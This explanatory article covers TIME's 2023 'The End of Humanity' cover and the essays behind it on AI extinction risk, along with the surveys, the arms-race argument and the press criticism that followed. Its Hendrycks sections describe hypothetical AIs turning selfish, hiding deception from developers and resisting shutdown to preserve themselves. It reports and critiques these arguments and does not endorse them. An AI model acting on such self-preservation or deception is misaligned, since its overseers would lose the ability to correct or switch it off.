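# TIME's "The End of Humanity" cover of June 2023

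## What did the cover show, and what led to it?

The American news magazine TIME ran a cover with the words "The End of Humanity" and the subtitle "How Real Is the Risk?" on its issue dated 12 June 2023. The cover was about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the risk that AI could drive humanity extinct or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. Days earlier, hundreds of people who research and build AI systems, including the heads of three leading companies, had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction. Later writers have mostly used the cover as a symbol of how the press reported on AI that year.

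The design's one trick is that the letters A and I, separated only by an N, glow inside the word "humanity", so the threat is spelled out within the name of what it threatens. TheWrap called this the "twist" in *Time Cover on AI Declaring ‘End of Humanity’ Slammed as Fake News*, and put the magazine's 2022 circulation at about 1.35 million.

The cover's designer is unknown. TIME reproduced the cover in an essay by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, but the picture in Hendrycks (2023), *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, is credited only as "TIME illustration". D.W. Pine, TIME's creative director, often writes about how particular covers were made, but his author page, TIME's *D.W. Pine*, lists nothing between February 2023 and October 2025. Nobody else on the art staff appears to have published an account, and TIME did not answer TheWrap's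 request for comment before TheWrap's article ran. Any interpretation of the design therefore relies on the cover itself and the magazine's habits.

It is also uncertain how many subscribers received this cover. TIME's website filed both the Hendrycks essay and a profile of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, under *Cover Story*. Magzter, a shop for digital magazines, lists two versions of the 12 June issue. The Hong Kong edition of TIME (2023) puts Hendrycks first, under the title "Uh-Oh, AI", while the US edition of TIME (2023) puts DeSantis first. TIME may well have printed different covers for different markets, though neither listing confirms this.

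### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

The events behind the cover took about six months. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022. Simons (2023) reported in *Keeping AI in Check* that by the following February some schools were banning it, Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI, and Google had issued a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Simons profiled Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and wrote about why the company favoured regulation. TIME's readers therefore saw a developer speak openly about the dangers of its product some weeks before the first of the year's open letters.

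*The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (Chow and Perrigo, 2023), TIME's cover story for the issue of 27 February to 6 March, reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, growing faster than Instagram or TikTok had. Edward Felsenthal, the editor-in-chief, had asked the two staff writers to explain why AI had suddenly become so prominent. In a newsletter to subscribers that did not mention extinction, they said readers should be "concerned at least as much as you're excited" (Chow and Perrigo, 2023). They compared AI companies with cryptocurrency and social media businesses, and asked whether AI companies were learning from those industries' public failures.

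For that cover, TIME printed a conversation in which its writers asked ChatGPT for its opinion of the story's title. According to 80 Level's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Featured on TIME Magazine's Cover*, the chatbot replied that the title was "thought-provoking" and might raise awareness of the risks of AI, but that some could find it "sensational or alarmist". 2communique's collection of AI-assisted magazine art credits Pine with the creative direction. TIME had thus made a joke at its own expense three months before "The End of Humanity", by printing the standard complaint about frightening AI headlines on its cover.

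The tone changed in March, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models. The letter described "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems, and more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk. Few signatures came from the leading AI laboratories, as Roose (2023) noted in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. This made it easy to read the letter as people outside those laboratories asking them to stop.

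TIME then published two opinion essays that went further than the letter. The first, at the end of March, was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task. Yudkowsky, who had declined to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, predicted that if anyone built such a system under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. The second essay, in April, was by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark compared the public mood to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which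 people shrug off an object on course to hit the Earth.

The industry's own agreement was still missing, but much of it came in May. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak more freely about the technology's potential harms. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Altman then told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Later that month, he and two colleagues proposed an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

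On 30 May CAIS released its one-sentence extinction statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the time Roose reported it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They are two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed.

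Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence so that people could sign it while disagreeing about which dangers mattered most and what to do about them. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees added their names. Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for industry figures who had until then voiced their concerns only in private. A week later, CJR's *Q&A* (2023), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, pointed out that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. The sentence also ranks the risk with nuclear war without giving a probability or a date.

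TIME posted the Hendrycks essay, which cites the extinction statement in its first sentence, the next evening, 31 May. There is no record of whether the editors planned the cover before they knew of the statement, but the two were connected because Hendrycks's organisation, CAIS, released the statement and Hendrycks wrote the essay that TIME ran with the cover. The companion essays by Katja Grace and Ian Bremmer came from outside CAIS.

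### How the design works

Illustrators of AI often fall back on humanoid robots and glowing brains. These pictures show the danger as a physical thing, usually one from films, so readers can object that no such machine exists. TIME's designers put the idea into words and used two letters instead of an illustration. This suits a warning whose signatories had agreed on the outcome but left the mechanism open. However, a newcomer who saw the cover on a screen and never opened the issue would get the conclusion with no hint of how a program that writes emails could end the human species.

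The cover's two lines of text give different impressions. "The End of Humanity" has no verb, so strictly it makes no claim, but a headline like that normally names something that has happened or is about to. The subtitle turns the event into a question, though "how real" asks about the size of a risk and assumes there is one. An editor could defend the combination as a fair summary of an open debate, but people rarely repeat a subtitle. TheWrap's headline described TIME as "declaring" the end of humanity, although its article mentioned the question and treated it as a sign that the magazine knew many people disagreed.

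The closest precedent for the cover's form is TIME's cover of 8 April 1966, which asked "Is God Dead?" TIME's *Is God Dead?* (2013) confirms that it was the magazine's first text-only cover. A New York Times obituary of John Elson, the religion editor who wrote the story, described giant blood-red letters on a black background, in a passage quoted by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). Elson had spent more than a year on the article, which was about radical currents in theology and came out as Easter and Passover approached. Readers sent 3,421 letters, by the count in TIME's *Is God Dead?*, a fifty-year retrospective, and one of them called it "a blasphemous outrage". Pine had this cover in mind in 2023. That March, while choosing a favourite cover from each year for the magazine's hundredth birthday, Pine wrote in TIME that 1966 was an obvious choice and praised the "provocative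 typographic" design. That falls well short of showing that the June cover borrowed from it. The wording also differs, because the 1966 cover consisted entirely of a question, while the 2023 cover could be quoted without its question.

As soon as the new cover appeared on Twitter, TheWrap reported, one user pointed to a less flattering precedent, TIME's old cover about the Y2K computer bug. Many programs stored years as two digits, so the year 2000 would read as 00 and date calculations would go wrong. TIME's issue of 18 January 1999 had the headline "The End of the World!?!" In *Remember Y2K?*, written for TIME fifteen years after the non-event, Rothman (2014) conceded that the magazine had put "the hysteria" on its cover, and added that the story inside concluded the world was unlikely to end. In a poll printed in the Y2K issue (TIME, 1999), some 59% were somewhat or very concerned about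 the bug and a third thought they might stockpile food and water, but only 9% expected the end of the world as they knew it.

The comparison with Y2K is weak as an argument about AI. The Y2K bug had a known cause, a fixed date and a repair that programmers could carry out in advance, and most forecasters in 1999 expected them to finish in time. None of this is true of the danger the extinction statement describes, so the quiet New Year of 2000 is poor evidence either way. The comparison works better as a remark about magazine covers. Both times, TIME made the worst outcome under discussion its headline and left the doubts to smaller type or punctuation. The 1999 cover, with its "!?!", was more playful and further from its story, since the Y2K article played down the catastrophe. Hendrycks argued in earnest that humans were on the way to losing their place as the dominant species, so the 2023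 headline, whatever its other faults, oversold his essay only a little.

### TIME's AI covers since 2023

Commentators treat the June 2023 cover as the emblem of its year, but it is missing from two collections where one would look for it. TIME's online archive has a row of four covers under the heading "Thinking machines": the Mark III computer (1950), "The Computer Society" (1978), "Can Machines Think?" (1996) and one from December 2025. The law professor Daniel Solove has published a collection of more than 80 magazine covers on AI and digital technology at TeachPrivacy, which includes a TIME cover from August 2023 but not the June one. The omissions may be chance, since TIME's selection is small and Solove asks readers to send in covers that are missing from his.

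TIME's run of AI covers ends with the 2025 Person of the Year, a title the magazine gave to the "Architects of AI". The announcement, quoted in Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI* (2025), praised them for "wowing and worrying humanity". TIME had honoured a technology itself in 1982, when it chose the personal computer, but in 2025 it chose the people who "imagined, designed, and built AI". There were two covers, and this time the artists' names are public. Arquitectura Viva's *TIME magazine names AI architects its Person of the Year* (2025) describes the first, by Peter Crowther, as showing workers on and around the giant letters "AI". For the second, Jason Seiler repainted *Lunch Atop a Skyscraper*, the 1932 photograph of builders eating on a steel beam high above New York, with eight leaders of the field in the builders' places.

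Three of the eight, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, had signed the extinction statement, and a fourth, Musk, had signed the pause letter. TIME's 2023 cover had shown the danger as two glowing letters with nobody behind them. The later cover turned the letters into a building site, with some of the people who had given the warning sitting above it as the builders. There is a long drop below them, and the picture can be read as a comment on recklessness. Arquitectura Viva's *The Time of AI* (2026) interpreted it partly that way. It also raised the possibility, which is only a critic's guess, that the position of the Stanford scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom the magazine's red border nearly cuts off, was a veiled plea for responsible use. In *State of the art* (2025), a note to readers in the same issue of TIME as the later cover, Pine focused on the human artists who make the magazine's covers and promised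 that their part in the work would not change.

In February 2026 TIME ran a cover about people affected by AI, entitled "The People vs. AI", with photographs by Benedict Evans. Sam Jacobs, by then editor-in-chief, wrote in TIME that the idea grew out of the Person of the Year choice. The editors had noticed that the United States leads in building much of the technology and is also among the countries most pessimistic about it. Andrew Chow, who had co-written the cover story of February 2023, went to find people who held the views reported in surveys. They included the parents of a child who died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot, a pastor in Texas who fears that AI is disconnecting families, and nurses and filmmakers worried about their work. Jacobs emphasised data centres, which had already begun to affect elections in Georgia and Virginia. The country had about 4,000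 of them, with nearly 3,000 more on the way. Jacobs did not list extinction among the fears.

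## What did the essays behind the cover argue?

TIME published three opinion essays with the cover. Dan Hendrycks wrote about natural selection among AI systems. Katja Grace, a researcher at the Berkeley group AI Impacts, questioned whether AI companies are in an arms race. Ian Bremmer, a foreign affairs columnist and editor-at-large at TIME, wrote about how governments should respond. Only two seem to have been printed. The contents list for the US edition of TIME (2023) includes *Survival of the Fittest* (Hendrycks, 2023) and *The AI détente* (Bremmer, 2023) but nothing by Grace, and a library catalogue lists *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (Grace, 2023) as a page on Time.com.

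The list shows no reported article about extinction and no essay by a sceptic. The only other item on AI is a short interview, *8 Questions* (Semuels, 2023), in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, talks mainly about jobs and calls AI a "co-pilot" for workers. TIME's website had run an interview with him, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Responds To Concerns About AI* (Semuels, 2023), on 9 May, three weeks before the extinction statement. The issue's long piece of reporting was the DeSantis profile, which had its own cover. WPTV's *Gov. Ron DeSantis graces cover of latest edition of Time magazine* (2023) describes the cover as an illustration of the governor peeling an orange.

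### Hendrycks on natural selection

Hendrycks starts by imagining a chief executive who acquires an AI assistant. At first it drafts emails and suggests purchases. It becomes better at this than the employees, so the executive gives it control of the whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts. After months without a mistake, the executive stops checking its work and starts setting open-ended goals, such as designing the next model in a product line or exploiting security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that hold back fall behind, and eventually the executive's own job is mostly nominal. Each handover is a sensible decision for the company that makes it, and no machine rebels. Hendrycks expects nations to face the same competitive pressure.

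The story explains why people might give up control, but not what sort of AI would receive it. To address that, Hendrycks borrows from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who proposed that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fitter ones spread more successfully. These conditions don't require genes, and the example in TIME is a social media platform's recommendation algorithm. Companies keep and refine the versions that hold people's attention and discontinue the others, so the algorithms become more addictive, and a platform that refuses to use them loses out to its competitors. Biologists have observed meaningful change in fruit flies in fewer than ten generations, and Hendrycks thinks AIs could adapt even faster.

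Hendrycks gives three reasons to worry about this. The first is that selection makes AI systems hard to control, since developers increasingly let them teach themselves and cannot follow how a neural network gets from input to output. The second is selfishness. A business that steals trade secrets when regulators are unlikely to notice will probably do better than an honest rival, and AIs that bring in money and influence may similarly displace AIs with stricter safeguards. "Selfish" describes behaviour here and implies no malice or awareness, so an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is selfish in this sense. The third is self-preservation, which he raises in reply to people who ask why nobody could just switch a dangerous AI off. The AI might belong to a hostile country, or run a power grid that people need to keep running. He adds that people will come to depend on the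 systems they are less likely to turn off.

Hendrycks spends much less of the essay on remedies. He wants governments to regulate AI before something goes wrong, because there may be no chance to fix it afterwards. He also wants them to fund safety research, because the market gives companies little reason to do so. He says this will be difficult because corporate investment in AI rose from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021, and competition within and between countries discourages even common-sense precautions.

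The best statement of the case is a longer paper from March 2023, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Its premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, meaning that they act in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others. For example, some companies could instruct their AIs never to break the law, while others only instruct theirs not to get caught. An AI with the looser instruction can do everything a stricter one can and more, so it will do better whenever an undetected crime is profitable. A careful developer cannot solve this alone, because less scrupulous AIs would outcompete the safe ones. Cooperation evolved among animals and people through kinship and the exchange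 of favours, but Hendrycks doubts that either would protect humans from AIs that no longer needed their help.

The paper supports Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, a formula for how a trait's frequency changes over time. In its simplest form, where offspring exactly resemble their parents, the average level of a trait changes each generation by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. If deceptive AIs spread more than honest ones, the covariance is positive and deception increases, but if developers and users discard deceptive AIs, it is negative and deception declines. The equation holds in both cases, so it doesn't show which to expect.

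### Breeders, customers and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and in many breeds they have favoured meek and obedient animals, so selection has worked against selfishness. The evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes mostly from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. In their view, Hendrycks shows that natural selection applies to AI by using a definition broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. Biologists call an animal domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that standard today's AI systems are domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop and release.

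Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition between companies changes this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that rival suppliers would let standards slip. They admit that AI is a harder case, since it has far more uses than a reactor and its engineers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, because an army could deliberately breed lethal systems. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich had disagreed about AI risk for years. By the time Boudry published a popular summary, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Friederich had become less worried about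 evolution in particular, though still worried about other disasters, and Boudry had come to take evolutionary scenarios more seriously.

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about the longer paper, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had not built a formal model, given that such models are common in biology and economics and Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that people adopt and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to reflect that people can set terms for an AI as an employer does for an employee, with rewards that make it worthwhile to do the job properly, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

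These objections seriously weaken the claim that competition by itself breeds selfish machines. They are less effective when developers cannot see the traits they are trying to select. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that really is, since developers can select only on what tests and customers reveal. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but selfishness could arise another way, because staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. The two philosophers mention this argument but set it aside. Selecting for good appearances would not remove a motive to stay switched on.

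The recommendation algorithms don't fully support either side. Engineers chose them deliberately, so they were domesticated, and by Hendrycks's account they still did massive harm. But they did not try to take control of anything. Calling AIs "selfish" obscures this difference between doing harm and seeking control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the evolutionary argument, applies the word even to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. Such behaviour might weaken human control, but it is very different from a drive to dominate.

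### The survey in Grace's essay

Grace began her essay for TIME with evidence that experts are frightened. In the summer of 2022 she had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers, and nearly half saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

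For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied, some only in part, a response rate of 17%. Grace's smaller number presumably counts those who answered this question, about 13% of those contacted. Respondents were asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". About 48% gave the worst outcome at least 10%. The median for that outcome was 5%, the mean was 14%, and a quarter of respondents put it at zero. The median for the best outcome was 10%. "Nearly half" and "5%" therefore describe the same answers, and a writer can make researchers seem alarmed or fairly calm by choosing which figure to quote.

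Since extinction was only an example, some people may have had other calamities in mind. AI Impacts also asked smaller groups about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median was again 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%, even though a specific event cannot be more likely than a general one that includes it. AI Impacts suggested that the higher figure was due either to chance, because different people answered each question, or to the common tendency to find a more detailed story more believable.

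The figure became less accurate as others repeated it. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* criticised Max Tegmark and the writers Tristan Harris and Yuval Noah Harari for spreading the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is such a risk. Grace herself was more careful and described only the people she had surveyed, though she left out the response rate.

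In October 2023 she and her colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most groups they checked had responded at similar rates, and researchers from the four added venues held much the same opinions as the rest. On the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was still 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper's own survey asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question, and the median answer was about 50%. The wording and the date differed, but a gap that large shows how much the results can depend on who takes part.

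Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised this problem in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation to take the survey, and guessed that surveys like this attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also named AI ethics conferences as top venues in their field. The comparison of response rates makes a large bias less likely, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer.

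The survey's estimates are poor evidence for any particular probability of extinction. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same odds of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many of them know little about the central ideas of AI safety. The survey is still good evidence that concern about extinction extended well beyond a few activists. Some prominent figures give higher estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk.

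### When racing is the losing move

Grace's essay in TIME starts from the survey but mainly argues against the claim that a responsible AI company must hurry because otherwise a reckless one will get there first. In a classic arms race, both sides spend heavily and neither gains an advantage, but a side that stops spending loses. Grace objects that in AI the winner may be the AI itself, so hurrying can be a mistake even for someone who cares only about their own interests. Whether hurrying is a mistake depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how others react, and how bad it is to come second.

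An invented example shows how much the value of second place matters. Two labs each choose between going carefully and sprinting. The risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing is 10% if neither sprints, 40% if one does and 60% if both do. If disaster is avoided, a lone sprinter has an 80% chance of finishing first, while labs that make the same choice each have a 50% chance. Winning is worth 100. If second place is worth nothing, a lone sprinter can expect 60% × 80% × 100 = 48, while two careful labs can each expect 90% × 50% × 100 = 45. The table gives one lab's expected result in every case.

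| Value of second place | This lab's choice | Rival is careful | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Careful | 45 | 12 |
| 0 | Sprint | 48 | 20 |
| 60 | Careful | 72 | 40.8 |
| 60 | Sprint | 55.2 | 32 |

When second place is worth nothing, each lab does better by sprinting, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore sprint and expect 20 each, although they could have had 45 each by going carefully. If the dangers are the same but second place is worth 60, each lab does better by going carefully whatever its rival does, so sprinting is a mistake. When second place is worth between about 9 and 29, each lab does best by copying the other, so an agreement that both could check might be enough to keep them careful.

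Grace's own analogy is a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and more carefully than Bob. Even a more careful sprint could break the ice. Grace recommends talking, making commitments others can observe, and lobbying governments for rules and agreements.

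The argument's weak point is that the people making the decision may value the prizes differently from everyone else. The public may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, but a researcher or investor who wants fame and money can care a great deal. That person may be in the upper half of the table while the public is in the lower half. Grace accepts this and concludes that the public should be wary of letting such people decide.

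She returned to the subject in April 2026 because people kept telling her that the companies obviously are racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what it is in their interest to do. If champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament. She now compares AI development to several cities, each straining to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing other cities pull is a poor reason to want the biggest horse in one's own square. She argues that the distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss agreements as hopeless. By then, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School, 2026),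 a Cambridge collection of essays, had also questioned the metaphor from the perspectives of diplomacy, economics and national security.

### Bremmer on harms and institutions

Bremmer's *How the World Must Respond to the AI Revolution*, the online version of "The AI détente", begins with medical breakthroughs and prosperity, then turns to the dangers. Bots and deepfakes will make it harder to tell truth from fiction, and China and its client states will improve their surveillance. Criminals and terrorists will find it easier to write malware, manipulate markets and create bioweapons. Inequality may grow within and between countries, and workers may lose their jobs faster than in earlier technological changes. Bots will also replace human companions for many people, which Bremmer thinks may be the most important challenge. Bioweapons could kill on an enormous scale, and he also fears that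 technological competition could lead to war between the United States and China. But he never describes AI escaping human control and wiping out humanity. Most of the harms he lists already exist or could grow out of ones that do.

Bremmer models his proposals on existing institutions. An AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, would establish which risks are most likely and most urgent. Regular conferences like the UN climate summits would bring together governments, scientists, companies and activists. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could help police the spread of AI, and the United States and China would negotiate an arms control agreement with mutual monitoring. Bremmer calls this last idea far-fetched, but notes that the Americans and Soviets managed something similar in the 1970s and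 1980s.

Bremmer also predicts that governments probably won't take the expensive steps until AI has caused real crises. That is plausible for deepfakes and fraud, where a scandal can prompt a law. But Hendrycks warns that there may be no second chance, and an agency that governments set up only after a disaster would be no use if the disaster were extinction.

### How real is the risk?

Only Grace's essay contains anything like a numerical answer to the question on the cover, and it apparently appeared only online. Hendrycks gave no probability in TIME, although Cowen's post credits him with one above 80%. The two printed essays covered how humans might lose control of AI and what governments could do about a range of other dangers, but neither included an estimate of how likely the end of humanity was.

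Hendrycks also does not explain how people would die out once AIs had replaced them as the dominant species. A permanent loss of control would still count as an existential risk, but most people who see the words "The End of Humanity" will think of extinction.

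## How did worried readers and sceptics respond?

Few reactions to the cover itself survive. TheWrap quoted two replies from Twitter. One was "Tech doomers at it again", using a usually hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity. The other called the cover "not only widely inaccurate but dangerous" and predicted that TIME would now struggle to claim it was fighting fake news. TheWrap also described the Y2K comparison and some jokes using Elmo, the Sesame Street puppet. The words "Slammed as Fake News" in its headline are therefore based on the second reply alone. The article gave no count of replies, and TIME had not commented when the article appeared.

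That person's complaint is hard to assess. A forecast can be unjustified, but nobody can check it as they would a false report, and it is unclear from the quoted words who was in danger.

People who took the extinction claim seriously seem to have cared more about the essays than the cover. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* summarised the Grace and Hendrycks essays without mentioning the cover, and AI Impacts (2023) did the same for Grace's essay in its quarterly newsletter. The podcast The AI Breakdown, however, took the cover as a sign that the subject had gone mainstream. Mowshowitz (2023), a worried writer, put Hendrycks's argument more simply in *AI #15*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, saying that if something fitter than you arrives, you should doubt whatever you think will hold it back. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that evolution designed everything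 on Earth, so it was strange to fear AI in particular because evolution might apply to it. Mowshowitz replied that the result would be a world without humans, which he could not accept, though Hanson could.

Two more remarks come from Techdirt's *2023*, a review of the year by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has often criticised coverage like TIME's. Robert Wiblin, research director at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that "AI extinction fears have largely won the public debate." Max Tegmark wrote that the "AI extinction threat is going mainstream." Weiss-Blatt quotes them after mentioning the year's two open letters, and neither quotation mentions the cover. The remarks suggest that some worried people thought they were winning, but not that they credited TIME.

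Others on the worried side disliked the celebrations. Mowshowitz quoted Yo Shavit, who called it "very dumb" to gloat over media attention. Shavit thought attention was the easy part and the hard part was building coalitions with the people the gloating annoyed. No prominent worried reader appears to have objected to the TIME cover, but one did object to a similar headline that month. The Times of London ran "Two years to save the world, says AI adviser" above a story based on interview comments by Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British government. Clifford protested that nobody knew when AI would become smarter than people, and that two years was the earliest end of a very broad range. If two years pass quietly after such a headline, readers may also stop listening to the people who believe the warning, just as the danger grows.

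The claim that the subject had gone mainstream was at least premature. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) assumed that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. That September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) said that, for the first time, an AI warning had "truly gone mainstream". Another Fortune article (2026) reported that the post passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. It added that Coxon's argument was not obviously new. Axios described millions of people learning only then that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction, a practice Grace had reported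 in TIME more than three years earlier.

### Weiss-Blatt's criticism of the press

Weiss-Blatt had criticised TIME before the cover appeared. In her April 2023 Techdirt article, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she wrote that headlines about psycho chatbots were funny in British tabloids, but that prestigious outlets had begun to publish the same sort of scaremongering. She cited Yudkowsky's essay in TIME as an example.

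Weiss-Blatt later described the cover as part of a competition among news outlets. By her account, it began in February 2023, when the New York Times published Kevin Roose's disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and other outlets then tried to outdo one another until TIME ran "The End of Humanity". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called the cover the competition's "apogee". The paper cited it from TIME's Asia and South Pacific edition, which fits the suspicion that TIME printed different covers for different markets.

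Both accounts borrow the phrase "a game of one-upmanship" from a report on panics about technology by the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF announced that report in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), dated 1 May, a month before the cover, so the phrase describes how panics work in general and is no evidence about TIME. The theory that outlets were competing to make the most outlandish claim also fits the examples badly, because the Daily Star, a British tabloid, had already warned in January of extinction by evil robots rising up "Like The Terminator". Between January and June, the warnings spread to more prestigious publications. That may be a better reason for concern, since readers expect more of those publications than of the Daily Star.

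ITIF's theory also predicts that fear will peak, the public will become harder to fool as it gets used to the technology, and the alarmists will move on to something newer. In Techdirt's *2024*, Weiss-Blatt judged that fear of AI had passed its peak, partly because California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill. That looked right for more than a year, but the response to Coxon's post does not fit it. The theory is also useful only in hindsight, because it assumes that the fears are mostly unfounded, which is what is in dispute.

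Weiss-Blatt's claim that frightening stories attract readers has better evidence. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, where she makes her fullest case, cites a Guardian journalist who said that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. An analysis of British coverage in early 2023 found that only 13% of headlines concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Weiss-Blatt adds an explanation from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that shallow or sensational stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers.

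These figures describe what people read, not why TIME's editors chose their cover. Sales figures for the issue would be needed to tell whether the cover sold copies. The 13% is also less striking than it sounds, because the remaining headlines could include neutral ones and warnings about cheating or fraud. Some of the journalists Weiss-Blatt interviewed gave reasons unrelated to clicks, attributing the more extreme coverage partly to the technology itself. Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker said that AI differs from social media because it could act on its own. Karen Hao, who covered AI for the Wall Street Journal, said the long-term worries grow out of real short-term ones.

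Weiss-Blatt's remaining complaint is that reporters rarely examine in depth the two overlapping movements that have promoted the idea of extinction by AI, or mention their biggest funders: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, until his cryptocurrency business collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried. The rationality movement, which formed around Yudkowsky's writing and the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruism tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good, and many of its members think that even a small chance of extinction justifies spending a great deal of money to prevent it. In Freethink she asks reporters to say who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She also wants them to look beyond utopia and apocalypse, avoid writing about AI as if it had human motives, and give more space to balanced voices with evidence.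 She says journalists need not denounce the movements.

Weiss-Blatt (2026) changed her emphasis in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*. She objected to a documentary that put Yudkowsky alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, arguing that treating two views as equal misleads people when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. This is a stronger demand than asking for context, and it requires showing that the evidence is that lopsided, which a history of who funded whom cannot do.

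### Who paid for the warnings?

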